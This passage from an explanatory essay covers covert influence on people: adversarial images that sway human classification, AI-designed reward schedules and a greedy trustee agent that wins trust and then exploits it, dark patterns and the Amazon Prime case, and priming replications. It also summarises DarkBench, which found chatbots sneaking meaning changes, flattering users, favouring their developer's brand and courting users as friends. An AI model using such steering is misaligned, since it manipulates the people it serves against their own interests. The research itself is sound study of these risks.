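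Both versions of the picture show the omelette equally, so the omelette can't guide people's choice between them, and even a very faint difference can decide it. A rate of 52% would result if people picked up the difference on 4 trials in 100 and guessed on the other 96, getting half of those right. To make someone see a cat, the same faint signal would have to outweigh all the evidence that the picture shows an omelette.

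A bias this small is a clear case of an unnoticed feature, because no single observer can see it. An experimenter needs about 2,500 independent choices before a rate of 52% is two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Someone who studied one pair of images, or asked a few colleagues, could not detect the effect, and the people it influenced could not report it.

The networks predicted the direction of the images' average effect on people, but were only a crude guide to which images would work. Across the experiments on pairs, the correlation between an image's effect on people and its effect on a separate network was between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two effects ranked the images identically.

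### Larger changes from more robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports the strongest results. The study used networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which developers repeatedly generate adversarial images and train the network to classify them correctly. Small meaningless changes to an image have less effect on such a network, so a search for changes that alter its classifications has to find other kinds, and these also affected people.

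Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each number. They put the numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, squared every change, added up the squares and took the square root. The result could be at most 30. An image in the study contained 150,528 numbers, so if the change is spread evenly, each number moves by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. A search could also concentrate the same budget, for example by turning 300 pixels from black to white and leaving all the others alone. For comparison, two unrelated photographs from the collection typically differ by about 130 on this measure.

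Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories of animal. Changes computed from an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but with changes computed from a robust network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect. The computed changes also worked on assorted pictures from the internet, where the rate was 55%. The disruption was about as strong whether people saw an image for 100 milliseconds or 800.

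These effects are large, but whether the viewers made a mistake is debatable. Elsayed and colleagues could still call an altered cat a cat because people with time to look agreed that it was one. They warned that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than people's own labels. If a photograph of a dog now has enough of a crab's features that most people call it a crab, "crab" may be a reasonable description. The result still matters to someone overseeing images, because the search found an efficient way to change what people report, which simple blending was not.

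### The crocodile test

Wichmann and Geirhos think that proper adversarial examples for people probably don't exist. They use the same standard that researchers apply to machines. An attacker must be able to take any image that people classify correctly, such as a photograph of bananas, and make them see any category chosen in advance, such as a crocodile, with a tiny change. A standard network can be fooled this way when no pixel value in the banana picture changes by more than 1% of the full scale, or about 2.5 levels out of 255.

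A convincing demonstration on people would use the same limit. Viewers would look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Ordinary illusions don't count because they depend on special arrangements of shapes, while an attack on a network can start from almost any picture.

None of the experiments described here meets this standard. The perturbations in the 2018 study were more than ten times too large, the exposure was too short, and the choices were between similar things, such as broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran and colleagues used small enough changes and gave people plenty of time, but viewers still recognised the original object. Gaziv and colleagues came closest to turning any picture into any category, but their typical change was about eight times the permitted maximum.

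Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, which a tiny perturbation can't alter much. This is a good reason to expect that the test will remain unmet, but it isn't proof. Every search so far has used a network in place of a human viewer, and a search with a better stand-in might find more. Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds for that reason.

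The standard is also much stricter than someone trying to influence people would need. An advertiser might pay for a photograph that makes 52% of people prefer one of two similar drinks, but has no use for a banana that looks like a crocodile.

### What transfer from networks to people shows

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein co-authored both the 2018 and the 2023 Google studies. In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), he suggests that if perturbations computed to fool image classifiers affect people even a little, the brain may have similar weaknesses. He fears that a system producing video, sound and text for one person, using that person's online history, could be nearly impossible to resist, and urges more concern about "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us".

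The effect looked larger in his demonstration than in the data. When he asked the audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, about 50% more hands went up for the one his team had perturbed towards "cat". The measured bias at that perturbation size was only 2 or 3 percentage points, and people in the audience may have been influenced by seeing one another's hands.

The usual reply is that transfer shows what people and networks have in common, which may be quite ordinary. Veerabadran and colleagues found effects from two very different network designs, so a quirk of one design is unlikely to explain them. They concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. When people compared images made with the two designs, they preferred those whose perturbations followed edges more closely, and edges carry information about shape. The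 published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* also infers that people and machines rely, or can rely, on some of the same features.

On this view, a picture perturbed towards "cat" contains a trace of real evidence for a cat, perhaps a hint of fur or the edge of an ear. Someone who calls it the more cat-like of two omelette pictures is therefore correct. The strength of the effect would depend on how much of this evidence the perturbation added, so an attacker couldn't expect a tiny change to have an enormous effect.

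This explanation accounts for both the weak effect at a limit of 2 and the strong effect in the study by Gaziv and colleagues, whose larger perturbations often contained recognisable parts of the target animal. It also makes these studies weaker evidence that people have arbitrary hidden vulnerabilities.

But a search that depends on transfer can find only the weaknesses that people share with networks. A search guided by people's reactions might find weaknesses that only people have. A meaningful feature can also be harmful and go unnoticed. Elsayed and colleagues worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy. A faint sneer, for example, would be a meaningful feature, but voters might not notice it. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation can produce that kind of impression.

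### Equal rewards in an unequal order

The images in the experiments steered people through details too fine to notice. A reward schedule can steer people even when they can see every reward, because the order of the rewards matters as well as the total.

Suppose that someone chooses between buttons A and B twelve times, and after each choice learns only whether the chosen button paid. Each button pays on six of the twelve trials:

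| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | – | ● | – | ● | – | ● | – | ● | – | ● | – | ● |
| B pays | – | – | – | – | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Now suppose the player sticks with a button until it fails twice in a row, then switches. A player who starts with A never sees two failures in a row, so presses A all twelve times. A player who starts with B gets nothing on the first two trials, switches to A and stays there for the other ten. If half the players start with each button, 92% of all choices go to A.

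An auditor who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong, since each button gives six rewards. If B's six rewards moved to trials 1 to 6, the totals wouldn't change, but a player who started with B would stay on it for eight trials instead of two. To recognise the bias, the auditor would need to know both the schedule and how people react to wins and losses. Players couldn't detect the bias from their own experience either. Those who started with A would collect six rewards from it and have no evidence about B.

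### A program that learned to place the rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the design of reward schedules that steer people's choices. They trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people in a two-option game to predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, to place rewards so that the first network would choose a target option as often as possible. Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary.

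The game lasted 100 trials, and each reward was a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option and set each trial's rewards before the player chose, but it could take account of everything the player had done in earlier trials. People chose the target option 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards, rather than with a group who played on a random schedule.

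In simulations, the adversary started by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other option, where the player was unlikely to find them. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. If a player tended to try the other option once and then come back, it placed a reward there just after the player had left. The rewards on the other option counted towards the required 25, but hardly anyone collected them.

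The adversary depended on an accurate model of people. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for keeping a running estimate of what each option is worth. It achieved 73% against that formula but only 58% against the network trained on human choices. A small model of people was enough. The supplement to the paper by Dezfouli and colleagues gives its size as ten recurrent units, which carry information from one trial to the next.

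Even this model overestimated the result, predicting 76% where real players reached 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who played later. They also warn more generally that an adversary can push its model into situations that never occurred in the training data, where the predictions may be poor.

### Causing mistakes and winning trust

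The second game tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar for the common "go" shape but hold back for the rare "no-go" one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, 90% of which had to be "go", and it received no information about how the player was doing. It placed more of the no-go trials towards the end, when people were more prone to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that staying alert for one short stretch wouldn't be enough to avoid mistakes.

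The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. That is about 23% more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The random-order group came first and supplied the training data, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of recruits.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee could return any amount of what it received. If the investor sent 10 units, the trustee received 30. If it then returned 10, both players would have 20.

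Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the adversary, which played the trustee. One was trained to earn as much as possible and played against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The other, which played against 155 people, was trained to equalize the two players' total earnings. Each did better at its goal than a trustee that made random repayments to 232 people (*p* < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand).

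The greedy version's early repayments look like those of a good partner. An observer who checked each round separately would see permitted moves, some of them kind. The harm came from the plan that connected these moves. The fair version shows that the same technique can also serve the player's interests.

### The choice engineering competition

The two-option game came from a competition organised by Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein. They invited teams to design reward schedules that would steer people as strongly as possible, again with 25 rewards for each option over 100 trials. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange the rewards in advance, so nobody could find the best one by testing them all on people. Some teams optimised their schedules against mathematical models of choice, and others used ideas from psychology. Altogether, 3,521 people each played against one entry.

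*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that two near-identical entries by one team steered people most strongly. Their algorithm was based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the target in a simple rhythm, with gaps that gradually grew from one trial to as many as four. If a player tried the other option, the rhythm stopped and resumed only when the player had committed to the target again. The algorithm rewarded the other option mostly when the player seemed unlikely to choose it, and left any remaining rewards for that option until the end.

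Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, about twice as often as the alternative. Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary achieved almost exactly the same rate, so a good hunch about people and some hand-written rules could match an automated search. But the search needs no hunch, which is why Dezfouli and colleagues could apply it to three quite different games.

AlphaGalileo's press release about the competition, *Beyond intuition*, instead gives the honour to a schedule based on CATIE, a model that predicts choices from recent averages, trends, habit and exploration. The two accounts are compatible if the press release counts only schedules fixed in advance. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues competed in a separate track for algorithms that responded to each player's choices, and they beat the best fixed schedule by roughly 5 percentage points.

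The steering seems to have cost players money, though not much. Among those who faced the regularity algorithm, players who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6. A player who tossed a coin on every trial would have collected about 25. Players weren't randomly assigned to split their choices evenly, so some other difference between them may explain part of the gap.

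Both options in these games were equally good and each reward was worth a cent, so players had little reason to resist. A schedule would probably have less influence over someone who already had a strong preference or a lot at stake. The players also didn't know that an algorithm was placing the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have helped. A warning might not have been enough, because the players' own results made the target look better. It had paid more often per choice than the alternative, since the algorithm had put so many of the alternative's rewards where nobody would find them.

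## Dark patterns, where everything is on the screen

The players in the reward games didn't know that an algorithm was steering them, but online shops and apps often steer people with designs that anyone can see. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers users to choices they would not otherwise make. It usually consists of ordinary buttons, boxes and sentences. A reviewer with a screenshot can see the whole output and may recognise the trick at once, but the screenshot doesn't show how many people fall for it.

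### Three common designs

An airline's booking page might add travel insurance to every order by ticking the box in advance. Some passengers never notice this *preselected option*. Others notice it and leave it alone because unticking takes effort, because they read the tick as a recommendation, or because removing the insurance feels like losing something they already have. The ticked box looks the same in every case, but the remedy differs, since a larger box would help only the passengers who had missed it.

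*Obstructed cancellation* makes leaving a service harder than joining it. A customer can start a subscription with one click but has to get through several pages to end it. Cancelling takes effort now, but the savings come a few pounds at a time, so it is tempting to put it off. Small losses at each step also add up. If 5% of people give up at each of six steps, 0.95⁶, or about 74%, finish cancelling and the other 26% stay subscribed.

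The third design is a refusal button worded to make the user feel guilty, which designers call *confirmshaming*. To decline an alarm system, for example, the user has to click "No, I'd rather leave my family unprotected". This is usually said to work because people avoid agreeing to a sentence that conflicts with how they see themselves. But users can easily see the ploy, and some may refuse out of irritation.

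### An experiment with a dubious subscription

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well such designs work. They offered a large sample of American adults a plan to protect them against identity theft, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants believed that the offer was real. Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

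| Version | How the offer looked | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Plain buttons to accept or decline | 11.3% |
| Mild | Accepting was preselected and "recommended"; declining took extra screens with guilt-laden wording | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | As in the mild version, then pages about identity theft with an enforced wait, and a confusing last question | 41.9% |

The mild version raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points and the aggressive one by 30.6. With roughly 600 people in each group, such a difference typically varies by only 2 or 3 points by chance. Some participants abandoned the aggressive version partway through, which could have inflated its acceptance rate. If they are all counted as refusals, the rate is still about 37%.

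Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly fee at random, from about $3 to about $9. Among people shown dark patterns, a higher price made no real difference to how many accepted. This suggests many of them weren't weighing the offer at all, although the free period may also have made the price seem remote.

People who saw the mild version were no more annoyed afterwards than the control group. The aggressive version did cause a backlash, but it came from people who had to keep refusing the plan. Those who gave in were about as content as people who had accepted through the plain buttons. A company that tracked only complaints would therefore hear mostly from people who had refused the plan, and might hear nothing about a mild design that more than doubled its sales.

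A second experiment tested designs separately. Hiding the price in less visible text, asking a trick question with a confusing negative, and putting obstacles in the way of refusing all worked very well. Guilt-laden wording and claims that many others had signed up had moderate effects. Messages telling people to act now did not increase acceptance.

An inspector would have had trouble predicting this order, because a message that demands immediate action looks pushy and small grey text looks like routine legal information. The urgent message failed here, so an inspector who assumed it worked would have been wrong. The ranking might change elsewhere, since urgency could matter more to someone booking one of the last hotel rooms in town than to someone who had never thought of buying identity protection. A researcher would have to test that on people too.

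### Recognising a pattern and still giving in

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people about dark patterns. Respondents generally knew that manipulative designs could influence their behaviour, and often recognised that a particular design was meant to do so, but they were less sure what harm it could do them. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues concluded that awareness doesn't give people the ability to resist, which suggests that a label or a short lesson in spotting dark patterns might not be enough to protect them.

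This was a survey, so it relied on people's own accounts of how susceptible they were. People may claim to be immune to a preselected box they have never noticed, or blame a design for a purchase they would have made anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that people feel unable to resist, but weaker evidence that they are unable to.

A later experiment, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, addressed this problem by giving participants a goal. Matthew Kugler, Lior Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra wanted a more realistic setting than the identity-theft offer, so they built several dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and asked people to choose the most private settings. Participants understood the task, but preselection, obstruction and confusing wording still led many to give up information. Repeatedly asking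 people to change their minds also worked.

Giving people a goal also made the results easier to interpret. Someone who accepted identity-theft protection in the earlier study might have decided that it was worth having, whereas someone who agrees to maximise their privacy and then shares their data has made a mistake by their own standard. However, people may care less about achieving a goal that a researcher has set than about protecting their own secrets.

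The evidence on who is most vulnerable is mixed. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (2025), by Amit Zac and colleagues, found that dark patterns affected every group studied, with only weak evidence that age, income or education made much difference. If susceptibility is this widespread, a safeguard limited to demographic groups thought to be vulnerable would leave out most of the people affected. The study also found that requiring an extra step, such as making a payment, reduced the patterns' effect.

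Recognizing a dark pattern may not help people resist it, partly because giving in can be convenient. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) describes an account by Maier and Harr in which users notice a design, assess it, weigh its convenience against the manipulation, and then accept or reject it. A person in a hurry may accept an unwanted newsletter to get past a pop-up. For this reason, *From Awareness to Action* proposes giving people tools to alter the web page as well as information about its tricks. Altering the page is much like covering the squares around Adelson's checker-shadow, which lets viewers see that the two marked squares are the same shade.

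### The Amazon Prime case

Companies can measure a dark pattern's effect far more easily than regulators can, because they control the page and record what every customer does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over its subscription service, Prime. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) defined dark patterns as designs that "trick users into making decisions they would not otherwise have made". Applying this definition means comparing what users decided with what they would have decided without the design, which is the kind of comparison that defines an effect.

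The complaint described two problems that anyone with an Amazon account could have looked for. At the checkout, according to CBS News, the option to buy without joining Prime was often harder to find, and some shoppers saw a button that didn't make clear it would also enrol them. Cancelling was also laborious, with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options by the FTC's count. The pages offered customers a discount, a way to turn off automatic renewal, and chances to change their minds. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

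US law requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to provide a "simple mechanism" for stopping the charges. In 2024 Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the FTC's claim that Iliad, Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, had broken this rule (National Law Journal, *Federal Judge Denies Amazon's Request to Dismiss FTC Lawsuit on Prime Subscriptions*, 2024). Both sides were arguing about the same screens. Counting clicks is a sensible way to decide whether a process is simple, but it doesn't measure how many people wanted to cancel and failed.

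In 2022 Business Insider reported, from internal Amazon documents, that Prime cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017 after Iliad's launch. The FTC also alleged that executives "slowed, avoided, and even undid" changes that they knew would reduce enrolment without consent (quoted in MediaPost), and that they resisted a simpler cancellation process because it hurt profits. If these allegations are right, Amazon's leaders had a fair idea of what the screens did. The public could see the screens, but the FTC's first published complaint had many of the details about them blacked out.

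Without a control group, even the company's figures can't rule out other causes for the 14% fall. A randomised test would rule these out, but it still wouldn't separate the customers who gave up on cancelling from those who happily took the discount, because Amazon's records would show both as having stayed.

In September 2025 Judge Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The company settled the rest of the case a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

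The refund scheme had to identify customers who hadn't really wanted Prime. Automatic refunds went to people who had joined through certain screens and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Their behaviour after the sale served as a rough sign of what they would have chosen. This rule can include a willing subscriber who forgot about the service and miss an unwilling one who used the free delivery. But willing and unwilling subscribers couldn't have been told apart from the screens alone, because they had all seen the same ones.

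### What European law asks a regulator to prove

In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because the site's paid blue tick misled people about which accounts it had verified.

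Article 25 applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that EU consumer and data-protection law already covers. In a policy brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued that neither its scope nor its enforcement was enough to prevent harmful design. They expect companies to keep producing manipulative and addictive features because companies make money by keeping people engaged.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament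 and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law came into force.

Article 10 would ban designs that are "likely to" deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour. A regulator would have to judge a design's probable effect, but wouldn't have to show that it had changed anyone's decision. Even that judgement would be unnecessary for practices that an annex lists as unfair in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, cites a count of ten such practices, including pre-ticked extras, nagging pop-ups and false claims that stock is low.

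With a blacklist, traders know what to avoid, and an inspector can enforce it with screenshots instead of running an experiment on each website. A listed practice can also deserve a ban even if it doesn't sway customers. For example, shops shouldn't be allowed to lie about their stock, even though the "act now" messages in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment failed.

The list will work less well against designs that nobody has thought of. A company that tries many versions of a page and keeps the most profitable may end up with a design that has no name. The Commission could add new practices to the list without reopening the law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and would extend it to the list's offline practices. To use it well, the Commission would need to find out which new designs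 change people's choices, and companies hold most of that evidence. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* notes that nobody yet knows how much scientific methods influence regulators' decisions about dark patterns.

The proposal would also change how the law treats vulnerability by recognising, besides age and disability, a serious misfortune or circumstance that impairs someone's judgement. A recently bereaved person could qualify, for example, even if a website shows them the same page as everyone else. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

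### Dark patterns in chatbot replies

A chatbot can steer people without any buttons, by what it writes. *DarkBench* (2025) is a set of 660 prompts for testing whether language models do so. It covers six kinds of behaviour:

- *brand bias*, or favouring the developer's own products
- *user retention*, such as presenting itself as the user's friend
- *sycophancy*, or agreeing with the user's beliefs to please them
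- *anthropomorphism*, or suggesting that it has human feelings or experiences
- *harmful generation*, or producing dangerous or misleading content
- *sneaking*, or changing the meaning of a text that the user asked it to rephrase or summarise

The researchers gave the prompts to fourteen models from five companies, and LLM judges decided whether each reply contained the behaviour. The judges found it in 48% of replies on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

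These figures help developers compare models, and a high rate of sneaking is a clear reason to look at how a model edits text. They don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote each prompt to bring out a particular behaviour. The categories also differ from dark patterns on websites. For example, a model that writes something dangerous at a user's request may do serious harm, but it hasn't steered the user away from what they wanted. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions and prompts may reflect their assumptions about how people interact with models.

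Like ImpactBench, *DarkBench* tests only what models write, so its percentages can't be used to rank the behaviours by their influence on users. Sycophancy could be rare in these tests and still change more minds than sneaking, just as small grey text led to more sales than an urgent warning.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's method would work here too. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that offers friendship or to an otherwise identical one that doesn't, then compare how long they stay, what they buy and whether they are glad of it a month later. This is harder to do with a chatbot than with a web page because each user receives different replies. Researchers could measure the effect of the model's tendency to offer friendship, but could not attribute it to any one sentence.

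## Priming research and effects that were wrongly assumed

The urgent messages in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment looked manipulative but did not increase sales. Observers of advertising and psychology have made larger mistakes of this kind, feeling sure of a hidden influence that was weak or absent. Many of these mistakes concern *priming*, in which exposure to one stimulus changes a person's response to a later one, often without the person noticing the link.

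### An invented experiment in a cinema

In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of Coca-Cola by inserting frames that read "Drink Coca-Cola" into a film. The frames were supposedly *subliminal*, meaning they passed too quickly for the audience to notice. Vicary could never reproduce the result, and in 1962 he admitted that the experiment had been a gimmick to attract clients to his failing business.

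Anyone who checked such a film frame by frame would find the messages and could fairly conclude that somebody was trying to influence the audience. But the only evidence that the attempt worked was Vicary's sales figures.

Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006) later ran real experiments in which they flashed the name of an iced tea on a screen and then asked people to choose between drinks. Only thirsty people became more likely to choose the iced tea. In a follow-up, Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues (2011) found that the flashed name did not help a brand that people already drank out of habit. Like the perturbed omelette pictures, the name seems to have tipped a choice between options that people liked about equally, which is far less than Vicary had claimed.

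### Words about old age and walking speed

John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996) had American students make sentences out of scrambled words in what looked like a language test. One group's words included some that Americans associate with old age. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* gives *wrinkles*, *gray* and *Florida* as examples. The control group got neutral words, such as *thirsty* and *clean*. An assistant then secretly timed the students as they left along a corridor, and those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly. Only one of 19 students questioned afterwards seemed aware of any influence.

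This became a standard example of unconscious influence, and its randomly assigned control group seemed to rule out other explanations. However, *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) pointed out two weaknesses. The experimenter who handed out the test could tell at a glance which version a student had, and might have treated the two groups differently. The assistant had also timed the walk with a stopwatch.

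Doyen and colleagues repeated the study with 120 Belgian students, twice the original number. The tests came in sealed envelopes, the experimenters did not know what result to expect, and hidden infrared sensors timed each student over the same 9.75 metres. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average, and the others took 6.39. This difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it was in the opposite direction to the original result.

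For a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues recruited ten people as experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly. They told the other half that the words would make people walk faster. To strengthen the belief, they arranged for each experimenter's first participant to be an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters knew which words each participant had read. They also used stopwatches, because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the sensors were unreliable. The average times in seconds were:

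| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Neutral words | Old-age words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.52 | 6.95 | +0.43 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 6.73 | 7.25 | +0.52 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.01 | 6.07 | +0.06 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 6.43 | 5.80 | −0.63 |

The sensors showed that the old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters probably behaved differently towards these participants, perhaps by moving or talking more slowly, though nobody recorded this. Experimenters who expected faster walking also recorded a gain of more than half a second on their stopwatches, which the sensors did not show.

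Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words affect walking speed, but only if the experimenter's behaviour encourages the same change. They reasoned that expectation alone can't explain the results, because participants whose experimenters expected the words to speed them up did not walk faster than the control group. They tested only about 25 people under each expectation, so this is weak evidence that the words had any effect.

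The experiment is stronger evidence that a control group isn't enough if the people running the study know who is in it. A company testing a chatbot's influence could make the same mistake by letting its interviewers know which users had talked to the persuasive version.

### Replications by other teams

Another well-known study reported that people did 13% better on a trivia test after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* calls the effect "an elusive phenomenon". In 2018 a joint project by 23 laboratories tested about 4,500 people and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

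In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible. The replications had an average of 434 participants, compared with 63 in the original studies, and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.72.

Results depended heavily on who ran the replication. When the team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 replications succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.03. If priming had no effect, chance would produce about one success in 52.

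Defenders of priming reply that the effects are subtle and depend on context, so a replication may fail only because something in the setting was different. That could well explain a few failures. But as Mac Giolla and colleagues point out, it could explain all of them only if some unknown condition cancelled the effect in every one of the 52 attempts. Even then, an influence that disappears whenever a new team tries to produce it would be of little use to a manipulator.

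### Why averaging the old studies doesn't settle the question

*Meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies, give much more favourable results for priming. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On Priming Action*, summarise one that covered 133 studies of words connected with actions or goals. The average effect on behaviour was about a third of a standard deviation, and they judged that publication bias had distorted it very little.

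Publication bias can make a prime that does nothing appear to work. Suppose 200 teams each test such a prime on 60 people, half of them controls. By chance, about five teams will get a statistically significant result in the expected direction. In samples this small, a result is significant only if the two groups differ by at least about half a standard deviation. If journals publish these five studies and reject the rest, readers will see five successful experiments, all with sizeable effects.

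Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and tried several ways of correcting for such bias:

| Studies included, or correction applied | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| Unpublished studies only | 0.26 |
| Correction for larger effects in small studies | 0.15 or 0.29, depending on the formula |
| Severe bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
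| Severe bias towards significant results in the expected direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real. They think it is more appropriate to assume a bias towards significant results in either direction, because their collection includes negative effects as well as positive ones. Another of their methods still gave an effect of 0.14 when they assumed that journals were 10,000 times more likely to publish a significant result. But researchers usually hope for the result that their theory predicts, so a bias towards predicted results, the assumption that gives 0.03, is hard to dismiss. The right estimate depends on how journals and researchers chose what to publish, which we can't learn from the published studies.

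Preregistration avoids part of this problem because researchers register their plan before collecting data, so they can't try several analyses and report the one that worked. Dai and colleagues warn that they had only 13 preregistered effects, mostly from replications, and that researchers who repeat a study can also make choices that favour a failed replication. That warning is fair for 13 results, but the independent replications collected by Mac Giolla and colleagues are more numerous and support the same conclusion. They are also better evidence than a corrected average, since they don't rely on guesses about missing studies. Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work (Dai …. Albarracin, 2023, Psych Bull)* (2026) objects that journals have never retracted the old studies, so new meta-analyses keep drawing on them.

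### The kind of priming that holds up

The failures concern *social priming*, the claim that a passing cue changes how people behave. *Semantic priming* is much better established. For example, people recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just read "nurse", because thinking of one makes the other easier to bring to mind.

A word can speed up people's response to a related word even when it is *masked*, meaning that it appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of such experiments with an average effect of 0.80 standard deviations. The brain evidently processes some words that people can't report seeing. But the response is only slightly quicker, and the effect usually fades within about a second. Vicary's story would require the flashed words to get people out of their seats, and Bargh's result would require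 a few words in a test to change how people walked minutes later.

### How researchers decide that someone was unaware

Even when an influence is real, it is hard to show that people were unaware of it. Someone may fail to notice the stimulus, fail to notice their own response, or notice both without connecting them. In Doyen's first experiment, only four people in the old-age group said the sentences were about old people. The researchers then showed everyone pictures of four kinds of people and asked which kind the test might have been about. The old-age group picked the elderly person more often than chance, so some of them had noticed more than they had said.

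In a review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, come immediately after the behaviour, ask about the information that guided it, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. A vague question at the end of a session meets few of these standards. People may have noticed the influence and forgotten it, or not thought it worth mentioning.

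A short test can also misclassify people by chance. Suppose someone can identify a flashed word on 60% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. On a test of 20 trials, this person has about a one-in-four chance of getting 10 or fewer right, and a researcher might then count them as unaware.

### What the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Amendments by the European Parliament added other manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. In the final version, the ban applies if four conditions hold:

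- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
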